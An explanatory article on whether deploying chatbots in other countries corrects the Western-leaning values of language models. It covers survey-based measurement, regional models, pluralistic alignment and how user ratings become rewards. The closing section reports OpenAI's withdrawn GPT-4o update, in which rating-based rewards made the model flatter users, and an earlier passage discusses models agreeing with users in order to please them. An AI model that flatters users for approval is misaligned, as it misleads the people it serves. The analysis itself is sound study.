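# Does deploying AI in other societies correct the cultural narrowness of its values?

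## What cultural narrowness is and how it is measured

A language model is a program that learns to write from very large amounts of text, and a chatbot is a language model adapted for conversation. People ask chatbots about marriage, faith, work and family, and the answers favour some values over others. A model is culturally narrow when its default answers match the values of a small set of societies and fit those of others poorly. Those societies are mostly the ones that psychologists have studied most and label WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialised, Rich and Democratic).

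Many developers expect use abroad to correct a model's cultural narrowness. The idea is that a company releases a model trained mainly on American and European material, people in Lagos and Hyderabad start using it, and their conversations supply what the original training lacked. Whether this happens matters more as a model's use spreads, because once most users live outside the developer's country, a poor fit between the model's values and theirs is the normal case.

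### How a model comes by its values

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their family has found them a good match, who is educated, financially stable and from a respected household. The user feels nothing for this person, but the relatives say that feelings come with time and have already begun to plan the wedding. The user asks the chatbot what to do.

The chatbot's answer depends on two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. If most of the advice in that text comes from English-language columns and forums, the most likely continuation is that nobody owes their parents a marriage. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour with example answers, rewards, and preference data, which records the answer a person or an AI judge preferred among several. A rater in Ohio may prefer "it is your life" to "meet a few more times and talk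 to an aunt you trust". Enough choices like that make the first kind of answer more likely for every user.

Developers seldom disclose who their raters are. The AI company Anthropic did so for a model whose opinions its researchers compared with those of people around the world in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). Most of the model's pretraining text was in English, and its human feedback came mainly from North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census. Anthropic had also trained it on a short list of written principles, some of which encouraged perspectives from outside the United States. Its default answers were still closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

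The marriage case is an example of value misgeneralization, in which a model applies values learned from one population's data to people or situations they do not fit. A model can do this even if it knows the culture. It can describe accurately how arranged marriages work and still weigh the writer's wishes against the family's as a North American rater would. Not every user in Hyderabad is worse off for this, since people within a country disagree, and some write to a chatbot because they want support in refusing a match.

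### The survey and the map

Judging whether a model's values are narrow requires a record of what people elsewhere value. Most studies use the World Values Survey, which has asked people in about 100 countries about religion, politics, family and morality in repeated waves since the 1980s. The newest wave available to *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) dates from 2017 to 2022, so a comparison made in 2026 measures a new model against answers that are four to nine years old.

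The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the survey into a map with two axes, based on ten indicators. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists them. The horizontal axis runs from survival values to self-expression values. According to *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), a society falls towards the survival end when its people put security before self-expression, describe themselves as not very happy, distrust others, would not sign a petition and believe that homosexuality is never justifiable. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and uses the other five indicators: the importance of God, attitudes to abortion, national pride, respect for authority, and an index of autonomy.

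Placing a model on this map takes four steps. The version described here is from *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026), which used 88 countries.

1. Average the answers to each of the ten questions within each country.
2. Standardise the averages, so that a question with a ten-point scale does not outweigh one with two options.
3. Apply principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted combinations of the ten answers along which countries differ most. The first two combinations, PC1 and PC2, become the axes after a rescaling to match the published map: x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01.
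4. Put the same ten questions to the model, demand a bare number or option, and run its answers through the same weights.

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) uses a simpler rule. It standardises each component and takes a plain average for each axis, using the same method for people and models so that any gap between them comes from their answers and not the scoring.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) made the method popular. It placed five generations of OpenAI's GPT models on the map and found all of them near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries, with an average position of (3.35, 0.50).

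### Comparing whole distributions of answers

A single point on a map doesn't show how much people within a country disagree. Durmus and colleagues therefore built GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international polls, and scored a model on its full distribution of answers. For each question, they recorded the probability the model gave each option (distribution P) and the share of a country's respondents who chose it (distribution Q). They converted the difference between P and Q into a similarity score and averaged it over all questions.

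The similarity is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. To find that distance, average the two distributions to get a midpoint M, measure how far P and Q each lie from M, and take the square root of the mean of the two results:

distance = √( ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M) ), where KL(P, M) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ)

The sum runs over the answer options. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) gives the same formula and notes that the distance is the same in both directions and lies between 0 (identical distributions) and 1 (no overlap).

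One question in the set is whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 per cent. The scores below treat the question as a choice between those two options.

| Country | Share choosing "a strong economy" | Distance from the model | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.2% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Turkey | 48.7% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
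| Russia | 83.1% | 0.78 | 0.22 |

The model is closest to the Americans, but still not close. A low similarity score can mean that a model favors different answers than people in a country do, or that it is nearly certain of one answer where they are divided. The score alone does not distinguish the two. Durmus and colleagues point out that models trained on human feedback tend to spread their probability less evenly across options, which lowers their similarity to any divided population.

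Comparing scores from different papers also requires care. Some papers, including *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which omits the square root. Subtracting the divergence from 1 would raise the American figure above to 0.79 and the Russian one to 0.40, without any change in the underlying opinions.

### Where models stood in 2026

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the map exercise with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and joint Saudi-Chinese developers. Ten of them answered enough questions to receive a position, and all ten landed on the self-expression side. Six of the positions:

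| Model | Developer's home | Survival (low) to self-expression (high) | Traditional (low) to secular-rational (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B | Europe | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |

The developer's country does not predict these numbers well. Yi-6B, a Chinese model, is almost exactly where Tao and colleagues found the average GPT model. The two Qwen models come from the same company but are much further apart than Yi-6B and GPT-4o. Most of the twelve models are small or were already old in 2026, so their exact positions are weak evidence about the newest systems.

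In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, a larger comparison with a similar result, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires. One had 19 World Values Survey items on whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable, and the other was a 36-item inventory of moral concerns. They then compared each model's pattern of answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American respondents. Every model resembled the Americans more. On the World Values Survey items, the models' similarity to Chinese respondents was 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans, on a scale from −1 to 1. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for models from Chinese developers. A few items accounted for much of the gap. Like the Americans, the models rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as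 less justifiable. Haslett and colleagues suggest that the causes are the dominance of English on the web, the training of some Chinese models on the output of American ones, and shared post-training methods, but they present these as guesses because the companies keep their training data secret.

In *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, however, Kan, He and colleagues (2026) found that Western and Chinese models differed sharply. Western models put individualist values such as autonomy first, while Chinese models favoured relational values such as harmony. They trace the difference to both stages of training. In *AI models as cultural beings*, Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) also report different cultural leanings in ChatGPT and ErnieBot, a Chinese chatbot.

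The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because Kan and colleagues compare models with each other, while Haslett and colleagues compare models with people. A Chinese model can give harmony more weight than an American model does and still be nearer to the average American than to the average Chinese respondent. Correction should be judged by the distance between models and people, and by that measure building a model in another country had changed little.

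Changing the language of a question can change a model's answers a good deal without bringing them much closer to the views of people who speak that language. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu asked GPT, Llama and two Chinese models 260 World Values Survey questions in English and in two Chinese scripts, and found that answers clustered by language more than by model. But Haslett and colleagues found that asking in Chinese made models only slightly more like Chinese respondents. When Durmus and colleagues asked questions in Russian, the answers still resembled American and European opinion more than Russian opinion.

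### How far the yardstick can be trusted

All these results rely on the assumption that a model has stable answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested this in *Randomness, Not Representation*, using five leading models of the time and 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the answer options or asked for an option's full text instead of its number, neither of which changes a question's meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

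Their second example shows how a question's format can create a finding. An earlier study had concluded from forced choices between two options that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by nationality. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for every pair among eleven countries and added a neutral option, which GPT-4o chose every time.

Nguyen and Ahmad measured how much noise affects models' positions on the map. For each model and question, they added the spread of answers over repeated runs to the spread over thirty rewordings of the instructions, then divided the sum by the spread between the models' average answers. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, meaning that the noise was larger than the differences between models. Switching from a neutral to a friendly or combative tone moved one model by 2.4 map units, about the distance between two countries. Llama3.1-8B refused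 questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused questions on national pride. Neither model was placed on the map, because the missing answers were to some of the questions that best distinguish cultures.

The models' exact cultural coordinates are unreliable, and a ranking of individual models by cultural position deserves little trust. The evidence that the models share a lean is stronger. Nguyen and Ahmad's ratio compares noise with the differences between models, so it can be high even if all the models lean the same way, as all ten did. They suspect that the lean may partly come from their test, which consisted of ten questions asked only in English. But Haslett and colleagues found the same lean with different questions, which they also asked in Chinese.

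### From survey answers to advice

Users are more likely to ask a chatbot what to do in a situation than to ask it to rate divorce from 1 to 10, and a model's survey answers may not predict its advice. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested advice directly by putting ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The dilemmas included the arranged marriage described above, a wife whose husband wants her to give up her career, and an eldest child with a job offer abroad and ageing parents at home. The prompts covered ten countries and were written in English or the local language, with or without a sentence naming the user's country. Two other language models scored each of the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the paper compared the scores with national averages on related World Values Survey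 items.

On average, the models' advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey figures. The gap was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. Among the topics, it was widest for the wife's career and the arranged marriage, at about 1.8 each. But on whether to challenge a manager's bad decision, the models' advice was slightly more deferential than the survey figures. Their advice to Japanese users was also more collectivist than Japanese survey answers, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to an outdated image of Japan in the training text.

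The sizes of these gaps are doubtful because the survey side of the comparison is weak. For the arranged marriage, the audit uses a survey item on divorce, which measures attitudes to ending a marriage rather than entering one. The audit identifies that item as question 45 of the survey, while Haslett and colleagues list divorce as question 185. Several national figures are exactly 1.00 or 5.00, including Nigeria's and Japan's on divorce. Jeripity Venkata explains these as averages at the ends of the answer scale, but that would require every respondent in a country to pick the same extreme answer.

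The raw scores avoid that difficulty and suggest less cultural narrowness. Replies to the American baseline prompts averaged 4.23. For the other nine countries, naming the country lowered the average to about 3.7, still on the individualist side. For India, the average was about 3, the midpoint of the scale, so the Indian gap depends entirely on the disputed survey figures. The raw scores also have a weakness, because they came from two AI judges that agreed only moderately and may share the leanings of the models they judged.

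The audit does show that a model's advice shifts when it is given a country. But cultural prompting, which means telling a model which country or culture to answer for without retraining it, can overshoot. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31 per cent of Russians call it unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8 per cent by default and 73.9 per cent when told to answer as a Russian. Khan and colleagues had models answer on behalf of 15 countries and found that the models differed more from real respondents than the countries differed from one another. Even with the better of two prompting methods, the difference was nearly twice as large. A model can evidently replace its default values with a caricature of another society's, so a real correction would have to draw on evidence about actual people.

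### What deployment would have to do

Deployment data are the conversations, ratings and other records produced when people use a released model. They are a plausible source of such evidence, but they correct a model's values only if five conditions hold in sequence. If any one of them fails, the values stay as they were.

1. People in other societies use the model, and they use it for questions on which values matter. A family that settles marriages without consulting a chatbot leaves no record of how it does so.
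2. Their use reveals their values. Someone who reads "it is your life", finds it useless and closes the window has told the developer very little.
3. The developer may collect the records and train on them, under the law and under its own promises to users, and chooses to do so.
4. The training changes how the model behaves. A model that has merely picked up more facts about matchmaking may go on giving the same advice.
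5. The change carries over to new situations, so that what the model learned from conversations about marriage also shapes its answer to the eldest child with the job offer abroad.

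## Four answers to whether deployment abroad corrects it

People who work on the problem give four main answers. Large developers expect use abroad to correct a model's cultural narrowness. Builders of regional models think each society has to make the correction itself. Advocates of pluralistic alignment, which means training or designing models to serve people whose values conflict, think training methods have to change first. Others want limits on any correction, because some local norms come from governments or violate people's rights.

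### Deployment corrects it

A team in San Francisco could not predict every question that families in Hyderabad will ask a chatbot. OpenAI makes the general point in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an account of how it writes the rules for its models' behaviour. It says some situations come to light only when very large numbers of people use a model. The company therefore practises iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, studying how people use it and applying the lessons to the next one. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI argues that releasing models helps safety more than it harms it, because theory alone cannot predict every problem. It adds that there is no single moral norm and that many values depend too much on culture and context to write down as rules. If so, developers have to learn those values from people, and a product with users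 in every country gives them far more people to learn from than a local panel of raters.

Users can influence a model in several ways. OpenAI uses their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), Meta announced that it would train its models on public posts by adults in the European Union and on people's conversations with its assistant, so that the models would "better understand and reflect their cultures, languages and history". Meta said it had been doing the same in other regions. Most of its examples, such as dialects, local facts and national styles of sarcasm, concern language and knowledge rather than values.

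A large foreign market also gives a developer a reason to collect data that its chat records lack. India is the second-largest market for Claude, and Anthropic (2026) reported that it had gathered better training data in ten Indian languages. It was also working with Indian organisations on tests of farming and legal tasks, which it would use to improve later models.

Developers add an argument from cost and quality. OpenAI argues in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) that few countries can build a leading model, so most do better to adapt the best one available, and that governments ask for this. OpenAI (2025) had already offered governments versions of ChatGPT adapted to their languages and cultures. By February 2026 it was testing one for students in Estonia that followed local curricula and teaching methods. On this view, an Estonian student gets both the best available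 model and local adaptation, while a country that builds its own may get a weaker model.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, and in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also conceded that one default could not suit 500 million weekly users, and hoped that "broader, democratic feedback" would help ChatGPT reflect the world's cultural values. OpenAI's case for learning from users therefore depends on the quality of the feedback as well as the amount.

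### Local builders must do it

Álvaro Soto directs Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence, which led the development of Latam-GPT, an open model for Latin America. Soto says that if a teacher in the region asks a large foreign model for an example, it will probably talk about George Washington. He thinks the makers of such models focus on other parts of the world, and that Latin Americans can't wait for them to find time to ask what the region needs. Rivero (2026) reports these remarks in *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* and puts the share of Spanish and Portuguese in existing models' training data at only 2 to 3 per cent.

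*What is Latam-GPT* (de Santos, 2026) reports that at the launch in February 2026, Gabriel Boric, then Chile's president, compared the wealth of material on the siege of Calais with how little there is on the siege of Chillán, a battle of Chilean independence. It also reports that the science minister, Aldo Valle, warned that a region that only uses other people's AI may lose part of its traditions. Chat records are a poor way to fill such gaps, because people ask chatbots about what they don't know and seldom explain what everyone around them takes for granted.

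Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fluent but Foreign* that the origin of training text matters as much as its language. Many developers of Indian models start from a foreign model and train it further on instructions machine-translated from English. An American advice column translated into Hindi still reflects American values. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that a small amount of such data cannot outweigh pretraining on text written mostly by Western internet users. They call for large collections of untranslated regional text and for training objectives that prioritize cultural fit. They also want local universities and civil-society groups to maintain collections of prompts and norms and decide what outsiders may use, a power that users lack when they can only opt out of a company's data collection.

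AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, builds SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asia. Leslie Teo, who heads its AI products, told the news outlet Context that Western models have "a very particular West Coast American bias" and that SEA-LION was an attempt to rebalance them. GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* describes how native speakers and linguists, whom the programme calls "culture owners", supply data and check the models' answers. The builders therefore have people whose job is to say when an answer is wrong for their society and why, which a large developer does not get from chat records.

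Money is the obvious difficulty. Latam-GPT began with about $550,000, and Alejandro Barros of the University of Chile told reporters that it had no chance of competing with the large global models. Rivero adds that a rich company could adapt its own model to Latin America at little cost. Soto replies that a region also needs models it can study, and compares researchers who lack them to scientists who want to study magnetic resonance imaging but have no scanner.

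### The methods must change

Developers and regional builders both assume that more data from the right people would help. Advocates of pluralistic alignment doubt that more data of the current kind would. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues observe in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) that training on human preferences fits a model to the average preference and so treats variation between people "as noise instead of signal".

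Suppose 60 of every 100 raters prefer the reply that tells a user to refuse an arranged match, and 40 prefer the reply that suggests another meeting. Training rewards the model for the more popular reply, and the model can learn to give it nearly every time. Ten times as many ratings would measure the 60–40 split more precisely, but the other 40 raters would still rarely see the reply they prefer.

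Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, point to an earlier problem, in the answers that raters see. Developers usually produce these answers by drawing several replies from a model. In their example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model almost never writes the religious reply, nobody can choose it, and the data contain only preferences between secular replies. A thumbs-down in ordinary use doesn't show what the user wanted either.

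Zhang and colleagues propose that developers ask the model to write four replies together that represent diverse values, instead of drawing four independently. Once the model has written a secular reply, it is less likely to write another. This works only if the model can already write a religious reply but doesn't by default, which they believe is the case. Most of them work at Meta, so some people inside a company that trains on its users' conversations have doubts about ordinary preference data.

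Advocates of pluralistic alignment don't reject feedback itself. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that averaging feedback seems democratic but erases legitimate differences between groups, though it accepts that developers could design feedback methods that preserve disagreement. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that when a user makes a contested claim about values, the model should make the disagreement visible rather than simply agree. If the model then changes its position, the user should be able to tell whether it had a reason or was trying to please. By that standard, a model that tells both traditional and liberal users what they want to hear is more agreeable, but its values are still as narrow as before.

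### Adaptation needs limits

A model that learned a society's values faithfully would also learn the harmful ones. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half of World Values Survey respondents say that taking a bribe is never justifiable. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, use this figure to argue against copying local preferences. They regard tolerance of bribery as a reasonable adaptation to bad institutions. But a model that helped people arrange bribes and find jobs through relatives would strengthen those institutions, which many of the same people want to escape.

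Kazeev and Phan therefore propose a minimum standard that applies everywhere: a model should solve the user's problem competently, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Beyond that, it should adapt by following local conventions without being asked and by presenting the range of reasonable views on real trade-offs, such as individualism against collectivism. They call career advice incompetent if it assumes that a user in a collectivist society is individualist. So a person can accept their minimum standard and still think that a chatbot's stock advice on arranged marriage needs correcting.

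Critics object that the floor is itself a Western product. Kazeev and Phan grant that any defence of it comes from within a tradition, but reply that each part can be checked against something other than opinion: accuracy against the facts, competence against outcomes, honesty against what the model itself represents as true, and lawfulness against whether rules apply predictably. This reply works better for bribery than for some of their other cases. They also object to models that would leave same-sex couples out of their answers in countries where most people reject homosexuality. Medical facts can refute the claim that homosexuality is an illness, but they don't settle whether a model should mention such couples, and lawfulness helps little in the 67 countries that criminalise same-sex relations. Protecting people there requires a principle of rights, which the floor does not include.

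OpenAI's rules for localization also call human rights paramount, and critics of regional models worry in particular about the influence of governments. Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, told Context that a model trained only on favourable articles about a government would probably adopt their view of it. When asked about Suharto, Indonesia's former president, an early SEA-LION model focused on his achievements, while Llama 2 and GPT-4 mentioned his human rights record. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Nicolas Suzor of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions on content, fears that repressive states' limits on speech may already affect what models write for users in free countries. In all these cases, the "local values" in the data may reflect the state's views more than its people's. AI Singapore responds that relying only on Western models perpetuates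 a different set of biases.

### Which answers fit together

Few people hold only one of these positions. AI Singapore builds on general models from several developers, including Meta's Llama, and Latam-GPT also started from Llama, so regional builders depend on the products they criticise. Agarwal and colleagues want new training objectives as well as local text. Sorensen and colleagues expect pretraining on more text from a population to help a model represent that population. They also accept some restrictions on which answers count as reasonable, so they disagree with Kazeev and Phan partly about whether representing a population or setting such limits comes first. OpenAI combines learning from users with rules that no local version may override.

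The stronger versions of these answers exclude one another. Ordinary use cannot be enough to correct a model if the candidate responses that raters see hide people's preferences and need to be redesigned. A community also cannot have the final say on its model's values if a common standard overrides its decisions.

### What would decide between them

The disagreements come down to five questions.

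**Does usage reveal the missing values?** Developers who rely on usage should expect conversations and ratings from India to differ from American ones roughly as survey answers do. Regional builders should expect mostly practical requests from people who have already adjusted to a foreign product. Computing and mathematics make up nearly half of Claude's use in India, which fits the builders' view, although the other half may include many conversations about family. Advocates of pluralistic alignment expect ratings to differ little as long as the candidate responses are alike. The developers' case would be weaker if Indian and American users rated marriage advice the same way even though surveys of the same people showed that they disagreed. If researchers could work out a country's survey answers from its chat records alone, those records would contain more than the doubters think.

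**Does local training shift a model's values?** Regional builders predict that it does when the text is plentiful and native. Developers predict that a modest adaptation of a strong general model will work as well. Agarwal and colleagues found that six Indian models were no closer to Indian values than global models, and *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) found that a model's local origin does not by itself guarantee much understanding of the country. These findings are evidence against the belief that building a model locally is enough, but weaker evidence against the call for untranslated text, because most of the Indian models had little of it. A model trained mainly on native text that still gave American advice would be stronger evidence against that call. The developers' prediction would look doubtful if their adaptations improved a model's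 Hindi and its knowledge of weddings but left its advice on marriage unchanged.

**Does safety training from the developer's country override local values?** Safety training teaches a model what to refuse and how to handle sensitive subjects. AI Singapore expects it to conflict with local values, and has built a separate safety filter because some Southeast Asian values differ from those in global models. Developers expect their rules to block serious harm without changing ordinary advice. They are wrong if a model gives locally fitting advice before safety training but not after. If its advice is equally individualist before and after, critics of safety training have blamed the wrong stage. A common floor of rules that changed advice on arranged marriage would also break its defenders' promise to leave such matters open.

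**Which values are the target?** A developer could aim to match a country's average opinion, the whole spread of opinion within it, or what people would endorse on reflection. Evidence can't determine which aim is right, but it can weaken the case for one. If users regret following advice they rated highly, their ratings are a poor target. If people who see several views side by side learn nothing from them and ask for one clear answer, pluralistic alignment loses some of its appeal. And if well-informed people in many societies reject parts of the common floor, Kazeev and Phan's claim that it expresses what people aspire to is hard to defend.

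The answers differ on who should decide a model's values. OpenAI takes suggestions from the public and expects feedback to change its rules over time, but its own staff approve the final version. If years of foreign feedback changed a model's tone and language but never its defaults on contested values, that would be evidence against this arrangement. Agarwal and colleagues would give local communities authority over their cultural data. Their proposal would be weaker if the groups in charge left out minorities and dissidents. A common standard needs someone to apply it evenly, and the Oversight Board found that leading models refused to write criticism of repressive governments more than twice as often as they refused to write criticism of freer ones.

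## What developers can learn from users in other countries

OpenAI reports in *From asking to doing* (2026) that more than a billion people use ChatGPT. More than half of its active users write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Developers therefore do have users in other countries, but how much they can learn about those users' values depends on who the users are, which of their conversations the company may train on, and how much a rating can express.

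### Who the users are

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues) found that, up to July 2025, ChatGPT use grew faster in poorer countries than in rich ones. OpenAI reports that since July 2023 the number of users has grown fastest, in percentage terms, in Africa and Asia. In the second quarter of 2026, Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose furthest in the company's ranking of countries by messages per person. The map in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) shows only each country's rank, not its number of messages per person, so a country that has climbed the ranking may still be far behind.

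In 2025 the United States accounted for 21.6 per cent of Claude's use, according to Anthropic's *Economic Research*. India came second, with 5.8 per cent in Anthropic's sample from that November. To compare countries of different sizes, Anthropic (2026) divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A score of 1 means that the two shares are equal.

| Country | Claude use relative to population | Date of figure |
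|---|---|---|
| Australia | more than 6 | mid-2026 |
| Singapore | 4.6 | 2025 |
| Canada | 2.9 | 2025 |
| Denmark | 2.1 | late 2025 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 | 2025 |
| India | 0.27 | 2025 |
| Nigeria | 0.2 | 2025 |

Most of these scores come from Anthropic's first comparison of countries. The Australian one comes from a press briefing reported in *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026). In the 2025 figures, the average working-age person in Singapore used Claude 23 times as much as the average one in Nigeria. Income accounts for much of the difference. Anthropic found that 1 per cent more income per person goes with 0.7 per cent more use per person, so a country with twice the income per person would use Claude about 60 per cent more per person.

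The gap in use between countries was not closing either. Anthropic (2026) reported that the 20 countries with the heaviest use of Claude per person raised their share of population-adjusted use from 45 to 48 per cent between August 2025 and February 2026. OpenAI, which sells a low-cost plan, describes the opposite trend for ChatGPT, so a developer's prices may affect which societies its users come from. Neither company offers its chatbot in mainland China, so the leading American developers get almost no deployment data from the society that Haslett and colleagues used to demonstrate the models' American lean.

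A country's users are rarely a cross-section of its population. India ranks 101st of 116 countries in Claude use per person. Anthropic traced more than half of Indian use to Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi, and found that software made up a larger share of tasks in India than in any other country. According to Rediff's *India's Use Of ChatGPT 4 Times Global Average* (2026), people aged 18 to 34 send about 80 per cent of India's consumer ChatGPT messages, and questions about coding are nearly three times as common as in the median country. In the arranged-marriage case, the young professional considering a match may well be a user, but the aunt who proposed it probably isn't, and more conversations from young professionals would not add her perspective.

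Less is known about users' education and sex. Anthropic estimates how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand a user's message, and the Indian average is 12.2 years, the same as the worldwide average at the time. This suggests that Indian users write like people who have finished secondary school, which many adults in India have not, though the estimate measures the text and is only a rough guide to the person. OpenAI infers from first names that women now account for most use of ChatGPT worldwide, but that men's majority is largest in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali. If a husband in Lahore wants his wife to give up her career, he is more likely than she is to ask ChatGPT about it.

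What people ask for also varies with income. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* found, from a free chatbot's records, that schoolwork dominated in low-income countries and that leisure use rose with income. Claude's records show a similar pattern. In India, 27.8 per cent of conversations were personal, against 34.7 per cent worldwide. Personal conversations matter most here because they include those about family and faith, although only some involve anything on which cultures differ. Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude had produced and found that 11 per cent had produced guidance. More than four fifths of those were personal.

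Developers should be able to learn more from users as personal use grows. Anthropic found that personal use of Claude rose from 35 to 42 per cent of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026. Part of the rise came from students doing less coursework over winter break, and part from new, more casual users. Anthropic expects early adopters everywhere to be technical people and later ones to use Claude more for everyday matters. If that holds, future records from India and Nigeria will show more of everyday life than today's do.

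### Which conversations a company may use

A model can learn from a conversation only if the developer is allowed to train on it. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company trains on conversations from individual accounts unless the user opts out. OpenAI may still use a conversation if a user who has opted out rates it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

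Anthropic used to train on consumer conversations only if users opted in. It reversed this in September 2025, so users now have to opt out (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists other ways conversations can enter training, including user feedback and flags for safety review. Safety reviewers can train models on flagged conversations to detect misuse, which is a different purpose from learning what users value.

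Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains by default on data from its business products or its API, which other firms use to build their own services. OpenAI asks organisations to opt in, and Anthropic makes exceptions for feedback and for customers who agree. These defaults exclude some of the most useful data. If a matchmaking service in Hyderabad built a Telugu-speaking adviser on Claude and spent a year correcting its tone with families, the conversations would show in detail how a foreign model's advice goes wrong, but by default Anthropic would not train on them.

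Privacy law also limits what developers can learn from users, and the limits differ by region. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people object when a company relies on its own legitimate interests to process their data. It also requires a stronger justification, such as explicit consent, for data that reveal someone's religious beliefs, political opinions or sexual orientation. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 relies mainly on consent. The European rule is strictest on the subjects where models and people outside the West disagree most, so a company that obeys it carefully may learn little about the religious views of Polish Catholics, even if it learns a great deal about how Polish users handle invoices.

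Companies' own precautions could have a similar effect. Anthropic separates conversations from users' account details before training and uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. This protects people, but if a filter removes a user's faith or family circumstances along with their name, the model is trained on advice without the facts that made it good or bad.

### How a rating becomes a reward

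A thumbs-up shows a developer only that one person liked one reply. Developers usually use these ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, which predicts how people would rate replies that nobody has rated yet.

1. Collect prompts, the replies to them, and people's ratings.
2. Fit the reward model, which gives each reply a score r. For thumbs, the predicted chance of a thumbs-up is 1 / (1 + e^(−r)). For a choice between replies A and B, the predicted chance that someone prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))), a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model.
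3. Let the chatbot write replies to many new prompts, score them with the reward model, and adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

The second step makes deployment promising because feedback on one subject can affect scores on another. A reward model trained on thousands of ratings of marriage advice also scores advice about a job abroad. But the reward model predicts ratings only from the text of the conversation. If that text doesn't indicate where the user lives, the model predicts a typical rater's rating, and heavy users in rich countries supply a large share of the ratings.

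Developers can also learn from unrated conversations. They can train a model to imitate exchanges that went well, or treat a user's correction as evidence that the previous reply failed. Suppose the chatbot tells a user "it's your life," and the user replies that nobody is forcing them and they want to know how to judge a person after two meetings. Developers can learn much more from this correction than from a thumbs-down, because it includes what the user wanted. But learning from corrections depends on users being willing to argue, and someone who takes the chatbot for an American product with American opinions may not bother.

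### What OpenAI's ratings taught GPT-4o

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is good evidence that users' ratings can change how a model behaves. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began to remove it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that the update had included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, along with other changes, including to how the model used memory. OpenAI concluded that together these changes had weakened its main reward, which had kept flattery in check. It also concluded that the ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

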